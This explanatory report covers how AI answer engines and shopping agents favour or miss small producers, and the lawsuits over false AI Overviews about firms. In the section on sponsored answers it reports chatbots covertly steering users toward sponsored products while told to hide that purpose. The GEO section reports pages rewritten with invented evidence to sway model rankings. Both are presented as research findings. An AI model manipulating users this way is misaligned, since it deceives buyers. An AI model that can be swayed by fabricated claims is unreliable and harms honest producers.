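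Shopping systems work in a similar order but often search product listings as well as articles. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) describes how Amazon's Rufus assistant, ChatGPT's shopping feature and Google's AI Mode first gather products and then choose among them. Google's system draws on 50 billion listings. If a workshop has never uploaded its stove to such a catalogue, the stove may be left out before the model compares any products.

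### Famous names and unknown ones

In an early study, *Global is Good, Local is Bad?*, Kamruzzaman, Nguyen and Kim (2024) found that language models linked global brands with positive qualities more often than they did local brands. They also found that mentioning a country could sometimes shift the preference towards that country's brands.

Current engines still name popular brands more often. Monaco and colleagues collected 19,200 answers to Italian shopping questions from GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Perplexity, and measured each brand's popularity by how often people searched for it on Google. The most popular fifth of brands appeared 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand, depending on the engine. Web search did not narrow the gap. A brand with ten times as many Google searches appeared in 0.87 more answers per 100 without web search and 0.89 more with it.

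Popular brands may make better products, so these figures alone do not show unfair treatment. The comparison also includes only brands that at least one engine named five times or more, so it leaves out producers that the engines never name, which probably include most workshops.

To separate the effect of the name from that of the product, the same researchers gave four models five product pages to rank and changed only the names on one of them. The page ranked 3.21 on average under its real brand and product names and 3.65 under invented ones, a drop of roughly one place in every two or three rankings. When the page carried the name of a real brand that did not make the product, a popular name did no better than a less popular one, but both did better than the invented name. A less popular firm that the model recognises may therefore be at little disadvantage, while a firm founded after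 the model's training starts at a greater one.

An unknown product can easily overcome this disadvantage when it is visibly better. In *Incumbent Advantage* (Chu and Hou, 2026), three models chose among ten skincare products, one from a real brand and nine from invented brands, with identical prices, ratings and descriptions. The models picked the real brand in all 670 trials. But an invented brand won half the time against the real one when its rating was about 0.075 stars higher, its price was about 7% lower, or it had 1.6 times as many reviews. Across a wider set of trials, price, ratings and reviews explained 82.4% of the variation in ranking, and brand explained 1.2%.

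The models in these experiments favor a famous name mainly when products are otherwise equal. But the researchers gave the models every product, so none could be missed in a search. A new workshop may also have few reviews, however good its stove is.

Well-known brands are not always recommended either. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (Malthouse, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested which brands six models recommended in five categories with web search turned off. The models never named L.L.Bean or Eddie Bauer for hiking jackets, or Braun or Philips for coffee makers. Recommendations had little connection with a market-research score for how salient each brand was to consumers, which the researchers took as evidence against a strong popularity bias. But the best predictor of a recommendation was how often people searched for the brand on Google,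 which is how Monaco and colleagues measured popularity, so the two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest.

### Requests that bring in other producers

Buyers can widen the choice by saying what they need. The tool brand Craftsman never appeared when Malthouse and colleagues asked only for a cordless drill, but it appeared in 35.4% of answers when the request described the buyer and the job, such as an amateur who builds things at weekends. L.L.Bean's rate rose only from zero to 5.4%. In the Italian study, the advantage of popular brands shrank by nearly a fifth when the buyer asked to spend as little as possible. Requests that state a need should help a workshop with a clear speciality, if some page explains what the stove is good for.

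The language of a question can matter even more. In *The Language of the Question Selects the Market*, Żatuchin (2026) asked ChatGPT for accounting software for freelancers, using internet connections in Germany, Norway, Turkey and Estonia. When asked in the local language, ChatGPT named domestic suppliers in all 24 runs and a global brand in only one. When asked in English from Turkey and Estonia, it named no domestic supplier in 12 runs. For project management software, it named no domestic supplier in any language, although some existed. Żatuchin suggests that national tax rules explain the difference between the two types of software. There were only six runs for each combination of country, language and software type, Żatuchin works for a firm in the visibility business, and a domestic supplier is not necessarily a small one.

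In Bali, AI answer engines were more likely to recommend well-documented venues. Having a website nearly doubled a venue's odds of being recommended, after adjusting for other factors, and listing prices raised them by about half. More reviews and more mentions on other websites were also associated with higher odds. Star ratings made no clear difference to whether a venue was recommended, but among recommended venues, those with higher ratings were more likely to be listed first.

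Pitenin did not assign websites at random, and a café that maintains one may be better run in other ways. Still, most small firms can set up a website and publish a price list. The engines also recommended 14 permanently closed venues a total of 93 times.

### Which sources supply the names

A workshop that makes stoves controls its own website but has to persuade a magazine to test its products, so it matters which of the two an answer engine cites. *Generative Engine Optimization* (Chen and Chen, 2025) sorts sources into companies' own sites, independent media, and social sites such as Reddit. For questions about the best cars in the United States, an OpenAI model with web search took 82% of its citations from independent media and none from social sites, compared with 45% and 15% for Google's ordinary results. The paper advises firms to concentrate on independent coverage.

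In other counts, company websites' share of citations ranges from minor to dominant. *Navigating the Shift* (2026) found that the mix of sources changes with the buyer's purpose. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026) found few citations to official sites, while *User First Intelligence* (2026) cites a commercial study that found a great many.

| Study | Questions and engines | Citations to companies' own sites |
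|---|---|---|
| Chen and Chen | Best cars in the United States, OpenAI model | 18% |
| Chen and Koudas | American home internet, ChatGPT | 64% |
| Chen and Koudas | American home internet, Gemini | 17% |
| *Navigating the Shift* | Questions from people ready to buy, several engines | 52–68% |
| *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* | Chinese-language engines | 13% |
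| Commercial study cited in *User First Intelligence* | More than 100 tracked brands, several engines | 78% |

Part of the spread comes from the type of question. *Navigating the Shift* found that independent media supplied 59–86% of citations when people were comparing products, and that company sites took over when they were ready to buy. The engine also matters, as ChatGPT and Gemini differed almost fourfold on the same questions about home internet. Gemini took 13% of its citations for those questions from Reddit, so an old forum complaint may count for more in one engine than in another. Definitions probably add to the differences, because a "corporate website" can belong to a retailer or a competitor.

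A stove workshop needs its own page to answer questions about fuel or price, and tests by other people to answer questions about the best stove. Monaco and colleagues found that for 36% of the brand mentions they could check, the name appeared only on pages the brand did not own.

### Generative engine optimisation

Generative engine optimisation, which Aggarwal and colleagues introduced in a 2024 paper, means changing web content so that answer engines mention or favour a product. According to Chen and Chen's summary, the paper tested adding quotations, statistics or references to a page, and measured how much of an answer drew on the page and how prominently. These changes raised visibility by up to 40%, with particularly strong gains for websites that ranked low in search.

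A critical survey, *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), rejects 40% as a general estimate because it was the highest gain on one measure in one set-up. The founding paper also dealt with pages that the engine had already retrieved. The survey warns that changes meant to influence the written answer can make a page harder to retrieve.

Much of the usual advice on getting pages cited by answer engines does little in a fair comparison. Chen and Koudas found that pages with a block of frequently asked questions received 18% more citations than pages without one. But popular websites use such blocks more often, and the advantage disappeared among pages from the same website, as it did for summary boxes, author details and special markup for machines. Pages whose titles and paragraphs closely matched people's questions did receive more citations, but all the page features together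 explained only 2.8% of the variation in ChatGPT's citations within a website, while the results of its own searches explained 32%.

Rewriting can matter more when the competing products are otherwise the same. In *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) published six versions of the same product for each of 80 fictional brands and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok to rank them. The version rewritten using feedback from earlier rankings came first for 66–76% of the brands, compared with 17% expected by chance. But in the Italian experiment, which compared five different products, rewrites that kept every fact moved a page by only 0.02 places. One possible explanation is that wording, like a famous name, mainly affects the choice between otherwise similar products.

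The tests by Kong and colleagues left out the hardest step for a small firm, getting its page found, because the researchers gave the engines the page addresses. Claude, which received the text directly, ranked the winning method last on average. Another method adds statistics, as the founding paper had suggested, and all 80 of its descriptions contained figures that the product specifications did not support. A workshop that used this method could end up publishing false claims about its own stove.

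Any advantage a brand gains from persuasive language may vanish once its rivals use it too. In tests by Chu and Hou, a famous brand's share of recommendations fell from 100% to 19.8% when one unknown brand used language that sounded like scientific evidence, some of it invented. When all nine unknown brands used such language, the famous brand's share recovered to 93.8%. Brands that didn't use it while others did received no recommendations, so each had a reason to use it even though together they gained almost nothing.

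Large firms can spread the cost of such work over more sales. If a consultant charges 200 euros a month and the workshop earns 40 euros per stove, it must sell five extra stoves a month to break even. That is 10% more for a workshop selling 50 stoves a month and 0.05% more for a brand selling 10,000 at the same margin. The work also needs repeating, because the pages an engine cites change. In the home internet data, two-week periods ten weeks apart shared only 14% of the variation in ChatGPT's citations within websites. *Generative Engine Optimization at Scale* (2026) describes visibility as an unsolved problem for small firms, start-ups and others with little presence online. The workshop's cheapest sensible step is to answer the questions buyers ask on its own site, including whether the stove stays lit in wind.

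### Sponsored answers

A producer that is not recommended may be able to buy an advertisement instead. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026, according to Chu and Hou. OpenAI places the ads below the answer, labels them, and says they do not influence the answer.

Advertising inside a chatbot conversation could be much more powerful than search advertising. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people used either a search engine or a chatbot to choose an e-book to receive. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. With conventional search placement, 22.4% of people chose a sponsored book, barely more than the 20% expected by chance. When chatbots promoted the sponsored books, 61.2% chose one. Most people did not notice the steering, and "Sponsored" labels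 did not significantly reduce it. When the researchers told the model to hide its purpose, fewer than 10% of people detected it.

The experiment tested deliberate persuasion, which differs from a labelled advertisement under an independent answer. People may also resist more when spending $150 on a stove than when choosing a free book. *Just Ask for a Table* showed that a short request from the user can usually remove such a bias, but someone who has not noticed any steering has little reason to ask. The technical barriers to such steering are low. *AdSteer* (2026) presents a method that adjusts a model's choice of each next word to work advertising into the answer's own sentences.

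Because sponsorship in the book experiment was random, the chatbots' success did not depend on promoting famous titles. Paid placement could therefore help an unknown workshop reach buyers. If companies auction these placements, though, the placements will tend to go to firms that earn the most from each new customer. A workshop that sells one model of stove may earn less per customer than a brand that later sells the same person tents and jackets.

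### Agents that buy for the user

Personal agents such as OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse can also make the purchase. Guo and colleagues note that Amazon's Alexa for Shopping already fills carts and handles routine orders. The buyer may then never read a description of the stove the agent bought or the ones it rejected.

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes et al., 2025) uses a mock online shop to study how AI agents choose products. Each page showed eight real Amazon products in two rows of four, and the agent had to buy one for a typical customer. The researchers randomly changed positions, prices, ratings, review counts and labels to measure the effect of each. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all now well behind the newest models.

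The table shows what happened to a product that the agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time.

| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating rises by 0.1 stars | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| The shop labels it "Overall Pick" | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| The shop labels it "Sponsored" | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |

Some brands of stapler received no sales. Position on the page also strongly affected which products the agents chose. Claude chose the same product about five times as often in the middle of the top row as in the bottom right corner, while GPT-4.1 favored the left-hand column. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. After an update, Gemini favored the top row instead of the bottom, so a producer could suddenly lose sales without any change in its product, price or reviews.

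The researchers' model can be used to estimate how much a lack of reviews would hurt a workshop. In it, a product's chance of selection is proportional to *e*ᵁ, where *U* is a score that includes

*a* × rating + *b* × ln(number of reviews)

For GPT-4.1, *a* is 8.3 and *b* is 0.739. If a rival stove has 4,000 reviews and the workshop's has 40, the rival's odds are 100^0.739, or about 30, times as high when everything else is equal. To cancel this, the workshop needs a rating advantage of 0.739 × ln(100) / 8.3, or about 0.41 stars. The figures for the other two models are also close to 0.4. Although the calculation probably extends the estimates beyond the changes the experiment tested, it suggests that an excellent small producer could compete with a mediocre large one but would have much less chance against a large one nearly as good.

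Product descriptions still matter when only an AI agent reads them. Allouah and colleagues had another model rewrite one product's description to appeal to the agent, without inventing features. The product's share of purchases rose by 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points on average, depending on the agent, though three-quarters of the individual rewrites had no clear effect.

Agents also need access to the shop. *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (2026) notes that established companies have sued over buying agents and that websites use tests and barriers to keep automated visitors out. A famous brand can block agents from its own shop and still expect people to look for it. If a workshop's website blocks agents by default, a buyer's agent may choose a different stove, and neither the workshop nor the buyer will know the sale was possible.

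## Who answers for a false statement about a firm or product

The operator of an answer engine has no general duty to recommend a firm's products, but a court may order it to stop making false statements about the firm. Two German courts issued such orders against Google in 2026. In Minnesota, a solar company is suing Google over AI Overviews that described a lawsuit nobody had filed. These cases involve accusations of serious misconduct, while most errors about small producers concern a product feature, an address or opening hours.

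### A false scam warning in Munich

Verlagshaus24 is the online shop of a Munich publishing house with 12 imprints. In January 2026, Google's search box suggested adding "Betrugsmasche", German for "scam", when someone typed the shop's name. The overview for that search on 20 January began with "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious business practices. It then listed the features of the supposed scam and advised readers what to do. A search on 26 January produced a similar text.

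According to the judgment of LG München I (2026), a regional court, the overviews linked the publishing house and its subsidiary GeraMond, which publishes books and magazines on technology and history, to companies neither had any connection with. The overviews also included claims that the publishers lured customers into subscriptions without their knowledge, demanded money from people who had already paid, and changed names to avoid being traced. The first source listed, a law firm's warning about another company, did not mention either publisher.

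On 2 February, the publishers' lawyers sent Google a letter and an email demanding that it stop. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that email address, and pointed them to a web form. The lawyers resubmitted the complaint through the form. A search on 10 February still produced much the same text. On 24 February, Google asked for more information.

The publishers applied for an interim injunction, and the court granted most of it on 28 May, 115 days after their first complaint. The order bars Google from repeating eight claims about the publishing house and seven about GeraMond, with a fine of up to 250,000 euros for each breach. The publishers had asked only for an order to stop the claims, so they received no compensation for sales lost in the meantime.

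### Google's arguments and the court's answers

Google argued mainly that an overview passes on information from other people's websites. Vetrugno explains the distinction behind this defence in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*. German law treats an ordinary search engine as an indirect interferer, which must act only after someone notifies it of an obvious violation. Germany's Federal Court of Justice justified this leniency in 2018 on the grounds that people cannot make practical use of the web without search engines and that a search company cannot check pages written by strangers.

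The Munich judges found that neither reason applied to overviews. Ordinary links already make the web usable, so an overview is only a convenience. Google can also compare an overview with the pages behind it without contacting anyone. The overview in this case had its own wording and structure, and it made claims that none of the linked pages contained. The judges therefore treated the overview as Google's own statement, and Google as a direct interferer.

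Google also argued that readers can follow the links and know not to trust AI blindly. The judges compared these readers to people who see only a newspaper's front page. A newspaper is responsible for a front-page claim that makes sense by itself, even if the article inside corrects it. The judges added that overviews would be much less useful if readers had to check every link.

Google argued that the publishers' complaints had not shown an obvious violation, because it had no way of knowing whether the publishers were connected to the other companies. The judges replied that Google could have compared the text with its sources and had not done so even after the complaint. They also refused to limit Google's duty to obvious violations. Under such a limit, victims of less obvious violations might have nobody to sue, because the websites had never made the claim and Google would not have to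 act on it. The judges left open whether Google has to check a statement before anyone complains about it, so the ruling is less helpful to a firm that has not yet found the error.

Google could point to real complaints on review sites and forums, where customers had described subscriptions they paid for but did not receive, unjustified payment reminders and unfriendly service. The judges found that these reviews showed dissatisfaction, but not hidden subscriptions or a link to the other companies. They also held that Google had to show that seriously damaging factual claims were true, and that a few reviews by unknown users were not enough. This holding could affect many answers about products, since answer engines often rely on such reviews.

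By the time of the hearing, Google was showing different overviews. One even included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. Google argued that an injunction was no longer necessary. The judges disagreed, because Google had not made a binding promise backed by a penalty, and its software might produce the old claims again. Such an order can be useful even after an answer has changed, because false claims can return, as the closure notice for the bookshop in Willoughby did.

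EU data protection law did not help the publishers because it protects only natural persons. A potter who trades under her own name might have rights that a company lacks, at least when the error is also about her personally.

### The appeal and a second ruling

The Munich ruling was not final in June. Connor (2026) reported on 12 June, in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*, that Google would appeal. German interim proceedings cannot reach the Federal Court of Justice, so another case will have to settle the question nationally. Vetrugno points to a May 2026 decision by the higher regional court in Hamm, which based a similar duty on unfair-competition law and allowed an appeal to the federal court.

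In October, *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* (Forrester, 2026) counted two German courts that treat AI answers as the platform's own speech. The second is probably the regional court in Aachen. *Google haftet für KI-Falschaussagen* (Schebitz, 2026) reported on 8 October that the court had barred Google from repeating false claims about a chief physician in AI Mode. The total depends on which cases are counted, since Vetrugno also mentions a 2025 ruling in Hamburg about a claim a chatbot had made up.

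*Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes the Aachen case. On 28 August, a colleague told the doctor about the answer that appeared when someone searched for his name and the German word for release from duties. The answer wrongly linked him to another former professor's suspension, criminal conviction and several employment lawsuits. The doctor wrote to Google that day, and Google replied that it would take no action. A lawyer's warning on 15 September also failed.

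The doctor got an injunction within six weeks of discovering the error, much sooner than the publishers did. As in Munich, Google knew of the complaint before the case reached court, so the outcome does not show whether Google would be liable for an error that nobody had reported.

### An invented lawsuit in Minnesota

Wolf River Electric installs solar panels in Minnesota. Its *Summons* (2025), the document that began its case, says that employees found a false overview on 2 September 2024. According to the overview, the state's attorney general was suing the company for misleading customers about savings, pressuring them and hiding fees. The attorney general had sued other solar companies but never Wolf River. The overview cited four pages, two of which did not mention Wolf River.

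Other searches produced different versions of the story. One dated the lawsuit to 2022 and another to March 2024. A third implied that Wolf River was among the companies that had returned more than $300,000 to consumers. As in Munich, Google's search box suggested the searches that led to these answers, including "Wolf River Electric lawsuit".

The story also spread beyond Google to Reddit, where a user wrote in February 2025 that the attorney general was suing Wolf River. A post like this can make an error harder to remove because answer engines can later cite it. Some overviews included instructions for complaining to the attorney general, and Wolf River says that several customers did so.

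Wolf River says four customers cancelled or turned down projects worth about $390,000 in total between 3 and 11 March 2025 after reading about the supposed lawsuit. One ended a $150,000 contract even after the company's chief executive explained that the story was false. A non-profit dropped a solar project and a lighting project with a combined value of about $174,000.

Wolf River claims far larger losses. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* reports that a letter sent with the complaint put them at $24.7 million for 2024. By June 2025, the estimate had risen to $110–210 million. The four customers are weak support for these figures because they left in 2025, not 2024, and the price of a project includes panels and labour that Wolf River no longer had to pay for.

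Google moved the case to federal court in June 2025. In January 2026, a federal judge sent it back to state court because Google had missed a 30-day deadline, counted from when it received the letter in March. The judge did not decide whether Google had defamed anyone.

Google also lost a bid to end another American case early, on 24 July 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). Robby Starbuck's suit over false AI statements can now continue, but this does not mean that he will win.

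### What an American plaintiff has to show

Section 230, a US law passed in 1996, generally protects websites from liability for what other people post. If Google links to a false review, the reviewer may be liable but Google usually is not. The protection does not cover content that a company wholly or partly creates. Wolf River Electric argues that Google created these statements, since they appeared nowhere else and the cited pages did not support them. ORF Middle East, a think tank, says more broadly that legal protections for intermediaries assume the intermediary did not write the unlawful statement.

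This argument is strongest when no source contains the claim. It is weaker if an overview accurately repeats a customer's false complaint that a stove leaks. Google chose and reworded the complaint, but the customer supplied the false information. A small producer may therefore have a better case over a false claim that originated in the overview than over one repeated from a review.

The plaintiff also has to show fault. A private person or firm suing for defamation generally has to prove at least carelessness, while a public figure has to prove that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the truth. A language model does not know or intend anything in the legal sense, so the question is likely to be what the company's staff knew and did. A complaint can be evidence that the company was on notice. The German publishers did not need to prove fault to get their injunction.

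Finally, the plaintiff may have to prove a loss. According to the Volokh Conspiracy, Wolf River's case is stronger than some earlier ones about AI because the company appears to have proof of loss and does not appear to be a public figure. Its customers explained why they were leaving, whereas someone who reads that a stove goes out in wind buys a different one without telling the manufacturer why.

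American law also distinguishes between defaming a firm and disparaging its product. The details vary by state, but the table shows the usual differences for a private firm.

| | Defaming the firm | Disparaging the product |
|---|---|---|
| Example of a false statement | The attorney general is suing the workshop for fraud | The workshop's stove goes out in wind |
| Proof of loss | Courts can sometimes presume it when the statement alleges misconduct in business | The firm usually has to prove specific financial losses |
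| Proof of fault | At least carelessness | Usually knowledge that the statement was false, or reckless disregard for the truth |

A false statement can both defame a firm and disparage its product, for example by claiming that a workshop knowingly sells stoves that leak. Wolf River relies mainly on defamation, but it also accuses Google of disparaging its services under Minnesota's deceptive trade practices law. On that claim, it asks for a court order to stop the disparagement and for its legal fees.

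### False statements that sound harmless

Many of the errors that cost small producers sales would be hard to pursue as either defamation or disparagement. A false claim that an app lacks a custom menu-bar picture, or that a baker is closing, does not make anyone think less of the developer or the baker. Such errors could still count as disparagement or a related wrong, but the firm would need to prove lost sales and usually also show that the AI company knew the statement was false or did not care whether it was true. Evidence that the AI company ignored a clear complaint might help show this knowledge or indifference. An invented feature, like the one ChatGPT attributed to Soundslice, does not even look like criticism.

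In the Munich case, an overview included the fairly neutral-sounding claim that the publishers worked with a particular debt-collection company. The judges did not consider this damaging enough to require Google to prove it was true, so the publishers had to show it was false. Because their sworn statement did not mention the claim, the judges refused to ban it.

A stove maker could probably supply the missing evidence by sending the court its manual. It would also have to show that the error harmed its standing as a business, which is easier for an error about wind than for one about which fuels the stove burns. Germany's civil code separately allows damages for false factual claims that are likely to harm someone's livelihood, if whoever made them should have known they were false. The Munich judges did not rely on that rule, so their decision does not show how it would apply to an answer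 engine.

The cost of going to court may matter more than the legal rules. Suppose the workshop normally sells 50 stoves a month, earns 40 euros on each, and loses ten sales a month because of a false statement about wind. That is a loss of 400 euros a month, or about 1,500 euros over the 115 days between the publishers' first complaint and their injunction. Lawyers could easily cost more than that. Even the publishers, who won on nearly every point, had to pay a fifth of the court costs. For most small producers, the right to sue over a product error will therefore be useful mainly as a threat to back up a complaint.

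### Whether liability would silence answers about small firms

Manic (2026) predicts in *A German Court Made Google Liable For What Its AI Says* that liability will make answer engines cautious, so that they stop naming ambiguous businesses. This would seriously harm unknown producers, which may lose more from being left out than from an unflattering description.

An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose an engine names a workshop in 10,000 answers a year, with a 2% chance of making a damaging false statement about it during that year. One such error in ten leads to a lawsuit that costs the operator 20,000 euros. The expected cost is

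0.02 × 0.1 × 20,000 = 40 euros a year

This is only 0.4 cents per answer, but few users would notice if the engine named another stove instead, so even a small legal risk could make it worthwhile to leave the workshop out.

The risk is much smaller if the operator is liable only after it ignores a complaint. Suppose half of these errors lead to a complaint, and the operator spends 50 euros checking and correcting each one. The expected cost falls to 0.50 euros a year, and the operator has little reason to avoid firms that have not complained. It may still find it easier to drop a firm that complains than to correct the answer. A court would find this hard to prevent, since the operator does not have to recommend anyone.

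Fear of lawsuits does not always lead operators to favour famous brands. An answer about a little-known firm may be more likely to contain an error, but a large company can more easily afford to sue. Operators can also reduce their risk by leaving out an accusation while still naming the firm. The Munich order bans specific claims and does not prevent Google from describing the publisher. After the complaint, at least one Google overview still named the publisher and now distinguished it from the dubious company. The judges noted that Google had offered no evidence for its suggestion that liability would make AI in search impossible.

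More worryingly, engines may drop true warnings. A seller that traps customers in subscriptions could complain, and reviews by unknown customers might not prove the accusation. In the earlier model of honest quality, liability would reduce false condemnations but also let more cheats escape exposure. Suppose answers expose 30% of cheats and condemn 5% of honest sellers, as in the last row of that example, and liability cuts false condemnations to 1%. Sellers then have a stronger reason to stay honest only if the answers still expose at least about 20% of cheats.

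### Remedies outside court

Courts deal with one complaint at a time, usually after customers have read the false statement. Other measures could prevent some errors or make them easier to correct, but they address different kinds of harm.

| Measure | Harm it can reduce | Harm it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Correction channel with deadlines | Errors that a producer has found, including minor ones | Errors that nobody reports |
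| Logged answers | Disputes over what an answer said and how many people saw it | The false statement itself |
| Outside audits | High error rates for particular kinds of product | One firm's lost sales |
| Labels | Readers' misplaced trust in generated text | Errors that readers still believe |
| Website opt-outs | Lost visits to sites whose content feeds the answers | Errors based on other people's pages |
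| EU platform duties | Widespread failures at the largest services | Most individual product errors |

A correction channel would probably help small producers most, because they would not have to prove that an error is defamatory. The Munich publishers had to submit their complaint twice and then waited about three weeks for a request for more information. A better system would accept complaints in one place, set a deadline for a decision and give reasons for any refusal. With a seven-day deadline, the workshop in the earlier example would lose about 90 euros in sales instead of 1,500. The system would also have to keep the error from returning, perhaps by checking later answers against the confirmed fact.

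Staff would have to check each complaint, since some sellers would report criticism that is true. If a check takes half an hour at 40 euros an hour, checking 100,000 complaints a year would cost 2 million euros. Google could afford that, but it could be a burden for a new competitor, so a law might give small services longer deadlines.

Logs would help when the operator disputes what its software produced. In Munich, the publishers relied on emailed copies of the overviews and a printed results page. A log could also limit arguments about losses. If 2,000 people saw a false statement and the workshop normally sells to one in every 100 people who look it up, it probably lost no more than about 20 sales because of the error. Storage is cheap, since a billion answers of 2,000 characters take up only about two terabytes. Privacy is the larger concern, because questions to a chatbot can reveal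 a lot about the person asking. For many purposes, the operator could keep the answer, the time and the sources without recording who asked.

Audits can find errors that producers never notice. To estimate an error rate of around 11% to within two percentage points, an auditor would need about 940 independent claims, and twice as many to measure well-known and little-known products separately. In practice the auditor would need more, because errors cluster within answers. Comparing claims with cited pages is fairly quick now that a language model can do most of it. Checking whether the pages are right takes longer, since someone has to consult manuals or test the products.

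A general warning label is easy to add but may not tell readers which sentence to doubt. Wolf River Electric says that Google's note about experimental AI appeared only after people clicked "Show more" and did not warn them that the answer might be false. A more prominent label could also change how people respond to accurate answers. In the car experiment, an "AI-Generated" label on balanced summaries raised enquiries but cut purchases. Marking individual doubtful claims is more promising. In Spatharioti and colleagues' experiment, highlighting helped people notice errors, but the software would first have to identify which claims to mark.

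Website opt-outs address the use of publishers' content rather than false statements about firms or products. MediaCat UK's *Study* reports that many British publishers have used a new option to keep their content out of AI Overviews and AI Mode. Google is testing the controls in Britain before introducing them elsewhere. The competition lawyer Tim Cowen called the British rules a first step because they give publishers no way to earn money from AI use of their work. Rao (2026), in *Are AI Overviews killing websites?*, reports that a US federal judge ruled for Google in cases brought by the education company Chegg and the magazine publisher Penske.

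An opt-out would not have helped the Munich publishers, because the false story did not come from their websites. Opt-outs can even hurt a small producer. If the few magazines or blogs that reviewed its product opt out, the answer may rely more on an old forum complaint.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest search engines to assess certain risks, including those to consumer protection, and to pay for independent audits every year. These checks could expose a general weakness, such as frequent confusion between firms with similar names, but they do not guarantee that a particular firm gets a correction. The Act also limits the liability of services that merely store other people's content, but LG München I held that Google could not use that protection for its overviews. The court found that the EU's AI Act gave the publishers no direct remedy and would at most have let them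 complain to a regulator.
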